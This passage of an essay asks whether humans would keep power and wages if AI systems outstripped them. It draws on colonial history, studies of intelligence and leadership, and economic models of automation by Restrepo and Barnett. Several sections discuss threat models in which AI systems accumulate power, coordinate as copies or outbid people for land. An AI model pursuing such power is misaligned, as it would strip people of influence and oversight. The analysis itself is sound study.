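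He may push this too far, because finance and ships were real advantages well before railways and machine guns. In the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India, which, along with British command of the sea, helped it annex the kingdom of Mysore. But his chronology is useful for the wider question. For about 250 years a modest and uneven gap gave Europeans trading posts in most of Asia and Africa. After the Industrial Revolution widened the gap, they took most of Africa and much of Asia in little more than a century. Quinine also helped them by making malaria less deadly. This pattern is better evidence than Cortés's career that a wider gap leaves the weaker side with less influence, because it covers many societies and doesn't depend on one man's luck.

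### Trade, treaties and land in North America

Trade between unequal societies is common and can last for generations. French and British merchants wanted beaver skins for hats. Native hunters could supply them more cheaply than newcomers who didn't know the country, and received metal tools, cloth and guns in return. A similar trade in deerskins developed farther south. For a time, Massachusetts accepted wampum, shell beads made by coastal peoples, as legal currency. While France and Britain were rivals, Native nations that didn't like one side's terms could also trade with the other or fight for it.

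This bargaining power depended on conditions Native people didn't control. France gave up Canada in 1763, which left fewer buyers to play against each other. Hunters killed off the beaver in many places, and fashionable men eventually switched from beaver hats to silk ones. Settlers wanted farmland more than skins, so they now had more to gain from Native people leaving than from trading with them.

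Much of the land changed hands through purchases and treaties, though often under the threat of force. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get valid title from Native nations, which in practice made the federal government the only lawful buyer. A Native nation had little hope of a good price when the only buyer had an army nearby and citizens already moving in.

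The Dawes Act of 1887 shows how a group can lose property without outright seizure. Native nations then held about 138 million acres, mostly as common land. The Act let the president divide a reservation into private plots. In its original form, it gave 160 acres to each head of a family, 80 to each single adult or orphaned child, and 40 to each other child. A hypothetical reservation of 200,000 acres might have 200 married couples, 100 single adults and 500 children living with their parents. The heads of families would receive 32,000 acres, the single adults 8,000 and the children 20,000, for a total of 60,000. The government could then buy the remaining 140,000 acres as "surplus" and open them to settlers.

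The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and paid no tax on it. A 1906 amendment let officials end the trust early for owners they judged competent. Once a trust ended, many owners sold their plots to pay debts or lost them for unpaid taxes. By 1934, when Congress stopped the policy, Native holdings had fallen by roughly 90 million acres, or 65%, to about 48 million acres. Most of the lost land was surplus land and other cessions rather than individual plots.

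Many supporters of the Act sincerely expected private farms to make Native families prosperous. The families had little say in the policy, because most Native people on reservations were not US citizens and could not vote for Congress. Older treaties didn't protect them either. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa and Comanche could give up more of their reservation only if three-quarters of their adult men agreed, but the Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could override the treaty.

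This history shows that owners may need influence over the courts and legislature to keep what the law says is theirs. A group that counts on its property to make up for lost political influence has the same difficulty. Property rights can still be worth something to a weaker group, since tens of millions of acres stayed in Native hands. The history can't settle whether more capable minds would respect human property.

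### Japan and the end of the colonial empires

Some weaker societies caught up. Japan had taken up European guns eagerly in the sixteenth century, but it had fallen behind by 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports. Within five years it had signed treaties that limited its power to set tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 sent officials abroad to study, hired foreign engineers and teachers, and introduced mass schooling and conscription. Japan recovered jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899, defeated Russia in 1905, and won full control of its tariffs in 1911, less than sixty years after the warships came. As it caught up with the West, it also pulled ahead of its neighbors, and by 1911 it had taken Taiwan and Korea as colonies.

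Learning from a more powerful society did not always protect the weaker one. The Cherokee in the south-eastern United States had their own writing system by 1821, and a written constitution and a newspaper by 1828. They won a Supreme Court case against the state of Georgia in 1832. In 1838 the US Army and state militias forced most of them west anyway, and thousands died. The Cherokee numbered fewer than 20,000 and their neighbours wanted their land, whereas Japan had more than 30 million people, its own government and an ocean between itself and the powers that threatened it. Sharman adds that some rulers who copied Western armies became easier to defeat than those who fought irregular wars.

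Decolonisation is a broader example. AI Impacts lists, among the objections to the second-species argument, that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. By the United Nations' count, about 750 million people lived in territories without self-government in 1945, and fewer than 2 million do today. Sharman also stresses that Europe's empires fell, and that many nineteenth-century colonies were prestige projects that added little to their owners' power.

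Counting independent countries exaggerates the recovery, though. Independence in the Americas mostly gave political rights to local whites and did much less for the people their ancestors had conquered. "India is Indian in a way that Peru is not Incan," as the Asian Review of Books puts it. Peru counts as an independent former colony, but the Inca state never came back. Colonised peoples regained self-rule mainly where they had remained the large majority. Independence didn't bring equal influence either, since a self-governing country can still have very little say over world trade or security.

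### Would recovery be possible across a wider gap?

Japan could catch up because the knowledge it needed could be taught and its people could learn it as well as anyone. A Japanese student could become as good a naval engineer as the British engineer who taught him, and could learn in a few years what others had taken generations to discover. Suppose the leading country is 100 steps ahead and discovers one new step a year, while the follower learns five. The gap closes in 25 years. If the leader instead discovers ten steps a year, a follower still learning five falls five steps further behind every year.

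If AI systems did research much faster than people, they could put humans in the second position, even if people could understand every discovery once it was explained. If the systems also thought in ways that people could not follow, some of the knowledge would not transfer at all. People might still use the products, as most people use telephones without knowing how to make one, but they would depend on whoever did know. Japan's example would then apply only if humans could improve their own minds or rely on AI systems to catch up for them, which would require systems they could trust.

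Recovery also depended on how hard it was for the rulers to stay in charge. In 1900 Britain governed around 300 million Indians with about a thousand senior civil servants, and most of the soldiers in its Indian army were Indian. When enough Indians stopped cooperating, British rule became expensive and then impractical. A ruler who doesn't need local clerks, soldiers or workers has much less to fear from a boycott or a strike. The Cherokee had little of this leverage because the settlers wanted their land, not their labour.

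Unlike the societies described here, humans are building the minds they may later have to deal with, and at the start they own the computers and write the laws. But a strong starting position is useful only if people can use it to secure lasting terms. Tlaxcala was in a strong position in the summer of 1520, when Cortés could hardly have survived without it, but Spain later broke treaties with its allies.

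## How much power does extra intelligence buy?

Individuals within one society differ in measured intelligence, so comparing them can help show what people gain by thinking better, which the conquest of Mexico can't. Sweden and Finland tested most of their young men for military service, and researchers have compared the scores with what the men went on to do.

### Who gets to the top?

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) reports the cognitive scores of Swedish politicians born between 1951 and 1980, from a test conscripts took at about 18. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with each point worth half a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and equals 15 points on most IQ scales.) Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the general male population, and MPs about 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly one Swedish man in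 four outscores the average mayor, and one in five outscores the average MP.

Family advantage explains only part of this, because elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by 70% of the margin by which they outscored the population. But the most intelligent groups in the study were not the most powerful. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists all outscored mayors. The academics had done poorly, however, when army psychologists interviewed conscripts with average or better scores to judge their potential as leaders. MPs are not clearly more powerful than mayors either, because Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary MP.

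Business looks similar. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied the cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, all measured at 18, of nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined, and chief executives differed from other skilled professionals mainly in non-cognitive ability. An earlier version of the study (2014) put the same group in the top 0.2% for pay, so 25 times as many people have traits in that range as have pay in that range. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the extra pay. Adams and colleagues concluded that good traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

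The evidence on top earners is more contested. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The researchers suspect that luck and social background matter a great deal at the top (University of Amsterdam, 2023). Their data covered only men, in one country, and one kind of ability.

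Sweden's neighbours don't fit this pattern. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö drew the same graph for Finland. It closely matched the Swedish one for the lower nine-tenths of earners, but in the top tenth the Finnish scores kept rising, and faster towards the very top. Terviö could not explain the difference. He, Bratsberg and Rogeberg later found the same steep rise in Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country, according to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). But the disagreement is about the last few percent of earners, and in all three countries the best-paid men score only about one standard deviation above the middle.

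What the ablest men go on to earn is also a better measure of how much intelligence raises pay than the average score of rich men. If pay depends on both ability and luck, the very richest will mostly be fairly able men who were extremely lucky, even if every extra point of ability raises a man's expected pay. Terviö found that pay rises with ability across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. Finnish men in the top 1% of cognitive scores had wages in the national top 1% in 11% of the years he observed. They were therefore far more likely than most people to earn that much, though in most years they didn't.

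Pay is also only a rough measure of power. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that wages in finance surged without any improvement in workers' measured talent. Invention may be a better guide to who changes the world. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of the Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

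Unlike all of these people, hereditary monarchs did not have to win their positions, so they can help show what intelligence does for someone who already has power. Simonton (1987) describes a study of 342 monarchs in which the more intelligent ones tended to be more distinguished leaders. American presidents show a similar pattern once they are in office. The correlation between their estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance is 0.55, which is high for research of this kind, though historians' admiration for a president may have influenced the estimates of his intelligence. But as the psychologist Cecil Gibb put it in 1969, "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins.

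### When followers can't follow the leader

Dean Keith Simonton offered a mathematical explanation in *Intelligence and personal influence in groups* (1985). He started by assuming that people follow whoever seems better than they are at solving problems. A person's influence is then the share of the group that is less intelligent. On the IQ scale Simonton used, with a standard deviation of 16, that share is 50% for somebody with an IQ of 100, 84% at 116 and 98% at 132. Under this assumption, influence keeps rising with intelligence, but each extra IQ point above 100 adds less.

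He then added two complications. People can't follow the reasoning of somebody more than about one standard deviation above them, so a very intelligent leader loses the bottom of the group. And members who are more intelligent than the leader can see the flaws in his ideas and may challenge him. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. Influence is the share of members who are less intelligent but can keep up, minus the share who are more intelligent:

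influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the most influential member therefore has an IQ of about 119.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but can keep up | More intelligent than the leader | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 108 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
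| 119 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 132 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 148 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

A leader's ideal IQ depends on the group's average. If members average 110, it is about 129. It also depends on the group's purpose, because people who want a task done will tolerate a wider gap than people who want encouragement.

Nobody tested the curve directly for three decades. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) then reported a study of 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. An average of nearly eight subordinates, peers and bosses rated each manager anonymously. Only 171 of the managers had taken a 12-minute intelligence test, and their average IQ was about 111. Given the likely intelligence of their staff, the theory predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124. For eight of the ten leadership styles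 that people associate with good leaders, ratings rose and then fell, peaking at about 120, which was within sampling error of the prediction. The study found no such curve for the styles that people associate with bad leaders.

The evidence that managers' ratings rise with IQ is stronger than the evidence that they fall above the peak. If the IQ scores followed a bell curve, only about 39 of the managers were above the peak, and about ten had IQs over 130. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola, which has to fall as steeply as it rises, so ratings that only levelled off could appear to fall. They stress that they measured how good the managers seemed to other people, which may differ from how good they were. They expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work is more about results.

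If Simonton is right, the less capable can limit a cleverer person's influence by failing to understand him or declining to accept him. This gives them a kind of veto where power depends on approval, as in elections and many promotions. It does little against an investor who outguesses the market, because the people on the other side of his trades don't have to understand him.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that an enormously intelligent mind would have no influence over people, because almost nobody could follow a mind six standard deviations above the group. That result depends on Simonton's assumption that leaders don't simplify what they say, for fear of seeming condescending to some listeners and shallow to others. Antonakis and colleagues point out that if a leader could put things simply and still satisfy everyone, comprehension would no longer limit influence, which would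 again rise with intelligence. Good teachers already explain things this way, and patients take pills whose chemistry they couldn't explain because doctors have a good record. A mind far above its audience could earn trust as doctors do, or advise somewhat less gifted people whom the audience does understand.

### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Acceptance by others is not the only thing that could limit how much power intelligence brings. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the standard argument for worrying about AI. One premise is that AI systems would gradually accumulate power and resources because these are more available to whoever is far more intelligent. She treats the steps of the argument as quantitative questions that people have mostly answered in words rather than numbers. For example, a system might plan well and forecast business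 trends to make Walmart more profitable but never try to control anything else, so it would make little use of its ability to gain power. Incentives also keep most ill-meaning people from doing anything too objectionable, although Grace expects them to work less well on more capable creatures.

Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. A child who has learned noughts and crosses properly will draw with any opponent, however intelligent. Chess turned out to have plenty of room above the human champion, and forecasting probably lies somewhere between the two. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, and forecasters lose points equal to the squared error of their forecast. Someone who says 50% will lose 0.25 points on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 60%, will lose 0.24. Extra intelligence barely improves the forecast here unless the forecaster can use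 it to find information that moves the 60% closer to certainty, and nobody knows how often such information exists.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time. Sometimes the data don't exist, as in particle physics, where theorists can't do much without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change can hold up a technology that works. And nothing can break the laws of physics. With better scientists, a drug company could choose more promising compounds and run fewer failed trials, but it couldn't learn a drug's ten-year side effects in two years.

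Amodei thought that AI might still compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, partly because a more intelligent system can find ways around other limits, for instance by inventing faster experiments. He has a commercial interest in AI, but his reasoning is sensible, because a limit that looks fixed is often fixed only for a given method.

Chaos is harder to get around, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add 20 days, and ones a million times more accurate would add 40. A more intelligent forecaster can build better instruments and models, but can't recover details that nobody measured.

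A superhuman mind could still shape events in a chaotic world without being able to predict them. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but can keep it upright by watching and correcting. A farmer who can't predict frost can build a greenhouse. Unpredictability mostly defeats long, intricate plans that allow no corrections. It also handicaps everyone, including anyone trying to predict a more capable opponent's next move.

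In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different step in the argument. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They attribute humanity's growing power to technology rather than better brains, and AI can add to that technology. They also made the testable prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

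The distinction between capability and power is sound. A prisoner may be far cleverer than the warden, but he gains power only if he can get the keys or persuade somebody who has them. However, the distinction doesn't show that capable AI systems will remain without power. People imprison someone to stop him from acting, whereas they build AI systems to do things, and a system with no access to money, networks or machinery is much less useful. Its owners therefore have a reason to give it some of that access.

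### Does the human range say anything about wider gaps?

The studies of conscripts and managers cover a narrow range, since everyone in them had a human brain, spoke a human language and grew up learning from other people. Height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, partly because short players reach that level only if they are exceptional in other ways, but this doesn't mean that a team of five-year-olds could win. The Swedish test also can't distinguish among the most able people, because the top 4% all get the same score.

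Another problem with IQ is that it ranks people and does not measure an amount of anything. The highest-ranked of eight billion people would, by definition, have an IQ of about 195, and a higher number would have no clear meaning. So it makes no sense to multiply the extra pay associated with one IQ point by the number of points an AI system is ahead.

Extending the Finnish earnings curve down to chimpanzees would suggest that they earn low wages, but they can't hold a job at all. Somewhere below the human range, the modest slope becomes much steeper. Cumulative culture explains much of this drop, so the drop doesn't show that there is a similar jump above us. Still, the comparison shows that differences in intelligence can have modest effects among humans and enormous effects outside the human range.

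There are reasons to expect a given increase in intelligence to add more power above the human range than within it. A brilliant person has one body and one working life, and her discoveries, such as vaccines, soon benefit people who could never have made them. A class of minds that kept its discoveries to itself would keep more of the advantage. Very able people also often prefer mathematics or medicine to ruling, so the weak link between intelligence and power among humans partly reflects their choices.

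Other considerations suggest that extra intelligence adds less power. We may already have made the easiest discoveries, and the remaining ones may depend more on slow experiments than on insight. The most capable minds might also reach the limit of how well a task can be done before they gain a large advantage. Humans also start with nearly all the resources, and a large head start can outweigh a gap in ability, just as a strong chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one.

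Even a small advantage can be decisive if there are enough opportunities to use it. A gambler who wins 51% of even one-dollar bets is hardly better off than anyone else on a single bet. After 10,000 bets, she can expect to be $200 ahead, with a standard deviation of about $100, so her chance of having made money is roughly 98%. Investors and advertisers make decisions in such numbers, so an edge too small to notice in any single case matters a great deal to them. A small advantage is less reliable in wars and revolutions, because they are rare, each one changes the conditions for the next, and a side with a 51% chance of winning a war still has nearly a 49% chance of losing everything.

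### Many copies of an ordinary mind

A capability gap can arise even if no mind is much more intelligent than a human. A million copies of software that did the work of a very good engineer would be enough, since human societies have to train their engineers one at a time. Diminishing returns to the intelligence of a single mind would not limit this sort of gap, although the speed of experiments and the supply of data still would.

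Copies of the same mind tend to make the same mistakes, more so than different people do. Suppose that 101 voters answer a yes-or-no question and that each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are perfect copies with the same information, they will all vote the same way and be right 60% of the time. Adding more such copies increases the amount of work they can do but doesn't improve their judgement. The owner could reduce the problem by giving the copies different information or training, but this would make them less alike.

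Similar minds can coordinate more easily, though. The Aztecs' neighbours outnumbered the Spaniards many times over but could not agree to act against them. People in large groups spend much of their effort on bargaining, checking up on each other and guarding against betrayal. Copies that wanted the same thing could skip most of this, so they could act together sooner than an equally intelligent group of humans. But copies with the same design may still want different things. If two copies each aimed to enrich a different employer, for example, they would compete as hard as the employers did.

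## Can the less capable still earn a living?

If an employer could run a million copies of a very good engineer, human engineers would have to compete with them for work. Cooks and accountants would face the same competition once AI systems and robots could do their jobs. Work gives people influence as well as income, because workers who are needed can bargain, strike or leave. Many people fear that nobody would hire a person if machines did everything better. Economists have a standard answer to this fear, which is correct but much less reassuring than it seems.

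### Why trade doesn't guarantee a living wage

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or cook 1,000 meals, while a person can write one report or cook 10 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. Whoever gives up the least of other goods to produce something has a comparative advantage in it, even if they are worse at producing everything, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

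Both sides gain if the person cooks and trades the meals for reports. Ten meals save the machine 0.01 hours, in which it can write 10 reports, so its owner benefits from trading fewer than 10 reports for the meals. The person could have written only one report in the hour spent cooking, so they benefit from receiving more than one. The same reasoning works for any numbers unless the machine is better at every task by exactly the same proportion.

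But the person's hourly wage can't exceed the rent on 0.01 hours of machine time, because at any higher wage the owner would have the machine cook instead. That caps the wage at $50 if machine time rents for $5,000 an hour, and at 10 cents if it rents for $10. Nothing ties the price of machine time to the price of food and housing, so people could have a comparative advantage, find willing employers and still be unable to feed themselves.

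These sums also leave out the cost of dealing with people. Somebody has to tell the cook what to make, check the meals and provide a kitchen, and if that costs more than 10 cents an hour, the trade isn't worth making. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell agreed that people may be hard to fit into a process that machines otherwise run. One slow or unreliable human step could slow production or make the product worse, so an employer might not want a person there even if that person worked for free.

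### A ceiling on wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work:

work done = human labour + compute used ÷ α

Compute means the computing resources that AI systems run on, and α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines AGI, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He covers physical work by assuming that computers can control machinery.

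He then divides work into two kinds. If the economy keeps growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, the price of that work rises without limit. "Supplementary" work can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands, and its price won't soar. He says this kind might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

Restrepo shows that AI systems eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, so comparative advantage doesn't leave any of it entirely to people. Suppose that AI systems produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. As compute grew, the supply of energy would multiply, but the number of deliveries would stay the same because the number of people wouldn't grow. Deliveries would become so valuable that it would be worth using some compute to make them. People may go on making deliveries, but machines would make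 them too.

Trade between a very large country and a small one works in a similar way. The small country can specialise in one good, but it can't make enough of it to meet the large country's needs, so the large country makes both goods and its costs set the price. In the cooking example, if machines have to cook some of the meals, a meal costs one report, and the human cook earns what 0.01 machine-hours earn. If people can cook all the meals anyone wants, the price falls and human cooks earn less.

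This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. People may still do such work, but only because they do it for less than the necessary compute would cost. If their wages rose above that cost, somebody would automate the work, so in the long run no wage can exceed it. Wages also don't fall to zero, because compute always has other uses and a person who saves some of it is worth paying.

The labour share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, has a ceiling too. Let "human compute" be the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. Then:

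labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (total compute + human compute)

Restrepo puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second in one passage and at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. For eight billion people, the wider range gives a total of 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷. He puts the world's total compute at 10²¹ today and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. The middle row of the table adds a level a million times today's.

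| Total compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share, brain at 10¹⁵ | Highest possible labour share, brain at 10¹⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.8% | 89% |
| 10⁵⁴ | practically zero | practically zero |

At today's level of compute, the ceiling rules out nothing. It falls to 50% when total compute equals human compute, which would take between 13 and 23 doublings from 10²¹. If compute doubled every year, the two brain estimates would put that point ten years apart. The starting figure is also out of date, because it comes from a count of AI chips in early 2023. A brain's raw capacity is only a stand-in for the compute that software would need to do a person's job, which could be much more or much less.

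A shrinking share need not mean lower pay. Restrepo argues that total wages in an AGI economy would be at least as high as before any automation. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and earn the old wages. In a competitive economy that already makes the best use of its workers, nobody could gain by doing this, so wages must already be at least that high.

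But higher pay would not bring back workers' bargaining power, because a strike would achieve little. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in an AGI economy "we would not be missed."

The transition to this economy could also hurt some workers. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly, although workers in a particular trade may be worse off for a while. If automation is waiting on better software instead, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a trade's wages, because its workers were earning a premium for being the only ones who could do the job.

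### How far to trust the model

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of his assumptions. Some work, such as sport, may be impossible to replace with compute, because people watch athletes to see human struggle and achievement. They don't think this would keep the labour share from falling, though. The economy could still grow without limit if machines did enough of the other work.

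Their doubts about wages are more damaging. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use a great deal of machinery and could lose from full automation even if his result is right. Thompson and David Autor found that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI could also gain enough political power to change how income is divided, and workers would then not receive the value they produce in the model.

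Restrepo also assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output, which may fail if the economy also needs inputs that are hard to increase, such as rare minerals. Compute may not keep growing as he assumes, either. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Automation can also be feasible but too expensive. One study of jobs that computer vision could already do estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

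These are good reasons to expect a slower transition, but they don't remove the ceiling on wages, which exists whenever employers can choose the cheaper of two ways to get the same work done.

### What happens when land is scarce?

Matthew Barnett, whose vision of a comfortable retirement for humanity came up earlier, is gloomier about wages than Restrepo. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he uses a standard formula for an economy's output, called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

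output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Because *a* is less than 1, more labour means lower wages if nothing else changes. AI systems that can do any job add to L, and software may be copied much faster than railways or factories can be built. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages would fall by about 94% if AI multiplied labour by 1,000 and left everything else the same.

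Barnett doesn't rely on this case, because AI systems could also build factories. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold but land stays fixed, wages fall to about half their original level (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.50). A millionfold increase would cut them to about a quarter.

The example's halving of wages is measured in goods in general, and a doubling of A would cancel it out. Wages fall much further when measured in land, which people need to grow food. Output grows about 500-fold on the same amount of land, so the rent on each acre also rises about 500-fold, and an hour's wage rents only about a thousandth as much land as before. Unless farms could produce food on far less land, a worker earning half as much as today could be unable to afford a meal. Barnett imagines AI owners outbidding farmers for land in this way.

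He expects technology to raise wages faster than the growing number of AI workers lowers them for many years, perhaps long after AGI arrives, because AI systems will speed up invention. But he doesn't think this can last forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once there is little left to invent, adding more AI workers pushes wages down.

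Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew until most people earned about a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers. Hunger would not reduce the number of AI workers, so in an economy full of them, wages could fall to the cost of running one, which may be much less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

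Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are his guesses, not results of the formula, which has no dates in it. The second figure is hard to reconcile with his view that technology is still far from its physical limits, unless AI makes most of the remaining inventions within a century. Both figures cover only wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post by a company that is trying to automate all work, predicts that investments and government payments will make most people richer even if wages fall below subsistence.

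Restrepo and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo accepts that his argument about the zone without AI fails if its residents have to compete with AI companies for land. He replies that AI could also expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would rise even if wages fell. In that case, the gains would go to people who own land, such as a farmer with her own fields, and a farm worker who rents a room would not share in them.

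### Will compute stay scarce?

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines an AI doctor that produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor who produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of value as an AI electrical engineer, using it for medicine would lose $1,000. The human doctor keeps her job because the compute is worth more in engineering.

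Readers often object that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith is right that using AI will always have some cost, however abundant compute becomes. He also argues that this cost keeps rising because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, but it need not. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute and wages both settle at fixed levels while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

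The evidence on the price of compute is mixed. Trammell told Patel that decades of progress in chips could be described as a halving of the value of computation every 18 months. Patel replied that the H100, a chip for running AI, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are available. A higher price for compute would raise the ceiling on wages if AI still needed the same amount of compute to do each job. But better software can reduce that amount. Thompson and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. If the compute needed to replace a doctor fell by anywhere near that factor, the price of compute would have to rise enormously to protect the doctor's wage.

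Smith claims only that well-paid jobs for everyone are possible. His argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. One such limit is the difficulty of building chip factories, since the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. Energy and land are different because people need them too. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might bid the price of energy so high that other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres taking too much energy or land, which means relying on governments to protect people's wages.

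Another hopeful argument draws on past automation. When machines become more productive, companies build more of them, but the number of people hardly changes. People become scarce relative to machines, so much of the gain goes to their wages. Electronic computers, for example, eliminated the job of doing sums by hand but made engineers and secretaries more productive. Perhaps this is why workers have received around 60% of all income for so long, as Patel notes, despite two centuries of automation.

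That record, though, comes from a world in which machines always needed people somewhere. Trammell pointed out in the same interview that nobody has yet automated any product's entire supply chain. In American electronics, capital receives only about half of the income once you count the work that went into the machines. AI that could do all of this work would end the shortage of workers that made human labor valuable. Companies could then respond to higher productivity by adding AI workers as easily as they add machines.

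### The horses that lost their jobs

Britain's working horses are an example of workers that machines replaced. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but horses stayed busy carrying goods to and from stations, ploughing fields and pulling cabs. Motor vehicles and tractors later took over these jobs too, and the number of working horses collapsed. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

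Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when lorries replaced them. Suppose a horse cost £50 a year to keep and a lorry could do the same hauling for £20. The owner would have gained from keeping a horse only if it cost less than £20 a year, and none did. Smith adds that the main expenses that drove horses out were land and labour rather than food, because calories were getting cheaper. Stables took up valuable urban land and looking after horses took human time, and people found more profitable uses for both. This is very close to Barnett's prediction about people and land.

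Still, people can use new machines to produce more, which horses can't. A carter who learns to drive a lorry can move far more goods than before, so the same machines could raise human wages and put horses out of work. People can also change trades. Many children of farm labourers found jobs in factories, and their grandchildren found jobs in offices, while horses could do little except pull and carry.

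Barnett and Restrepo start from the assumption that AI can do all work, which would remove both advantages. The lorry wouldn't need a driver, and AI could already do any new trade a person might learn. The example of the horse is therefore a reasonable guide to wages after complete automation, though a poor one to the next wave of automation.

Horses also had no say in what happened to them. Owners decided how many to breed and sent the surplus to slaughter. People can own land and shares, vote, and demand a pension, so they can survive losing their jobs. But these protections would not make their work more valuable.

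Another difference is that some customers want a person to do the work, whereas nobody who ordered coal cared whether a horse delivered it. Horses are still common in racing and riding, where people want a horse, but those activities support far fewer of them than haulage did. If enough customers prefer a person, human jobs could survive even when machines do the work better.

### Paying for the human touch

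In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas thinks this demand could support a large part of the economy. He calls that part the relational sector and defines it as work in which the human being is part of what the customer pays for. It includes singers, nurses, teachers and therapists. A doctor's job might survive because patients want a person to tell them the diagnosis, even if machines do the tests, choose the treatment and fill in the insurance forms.

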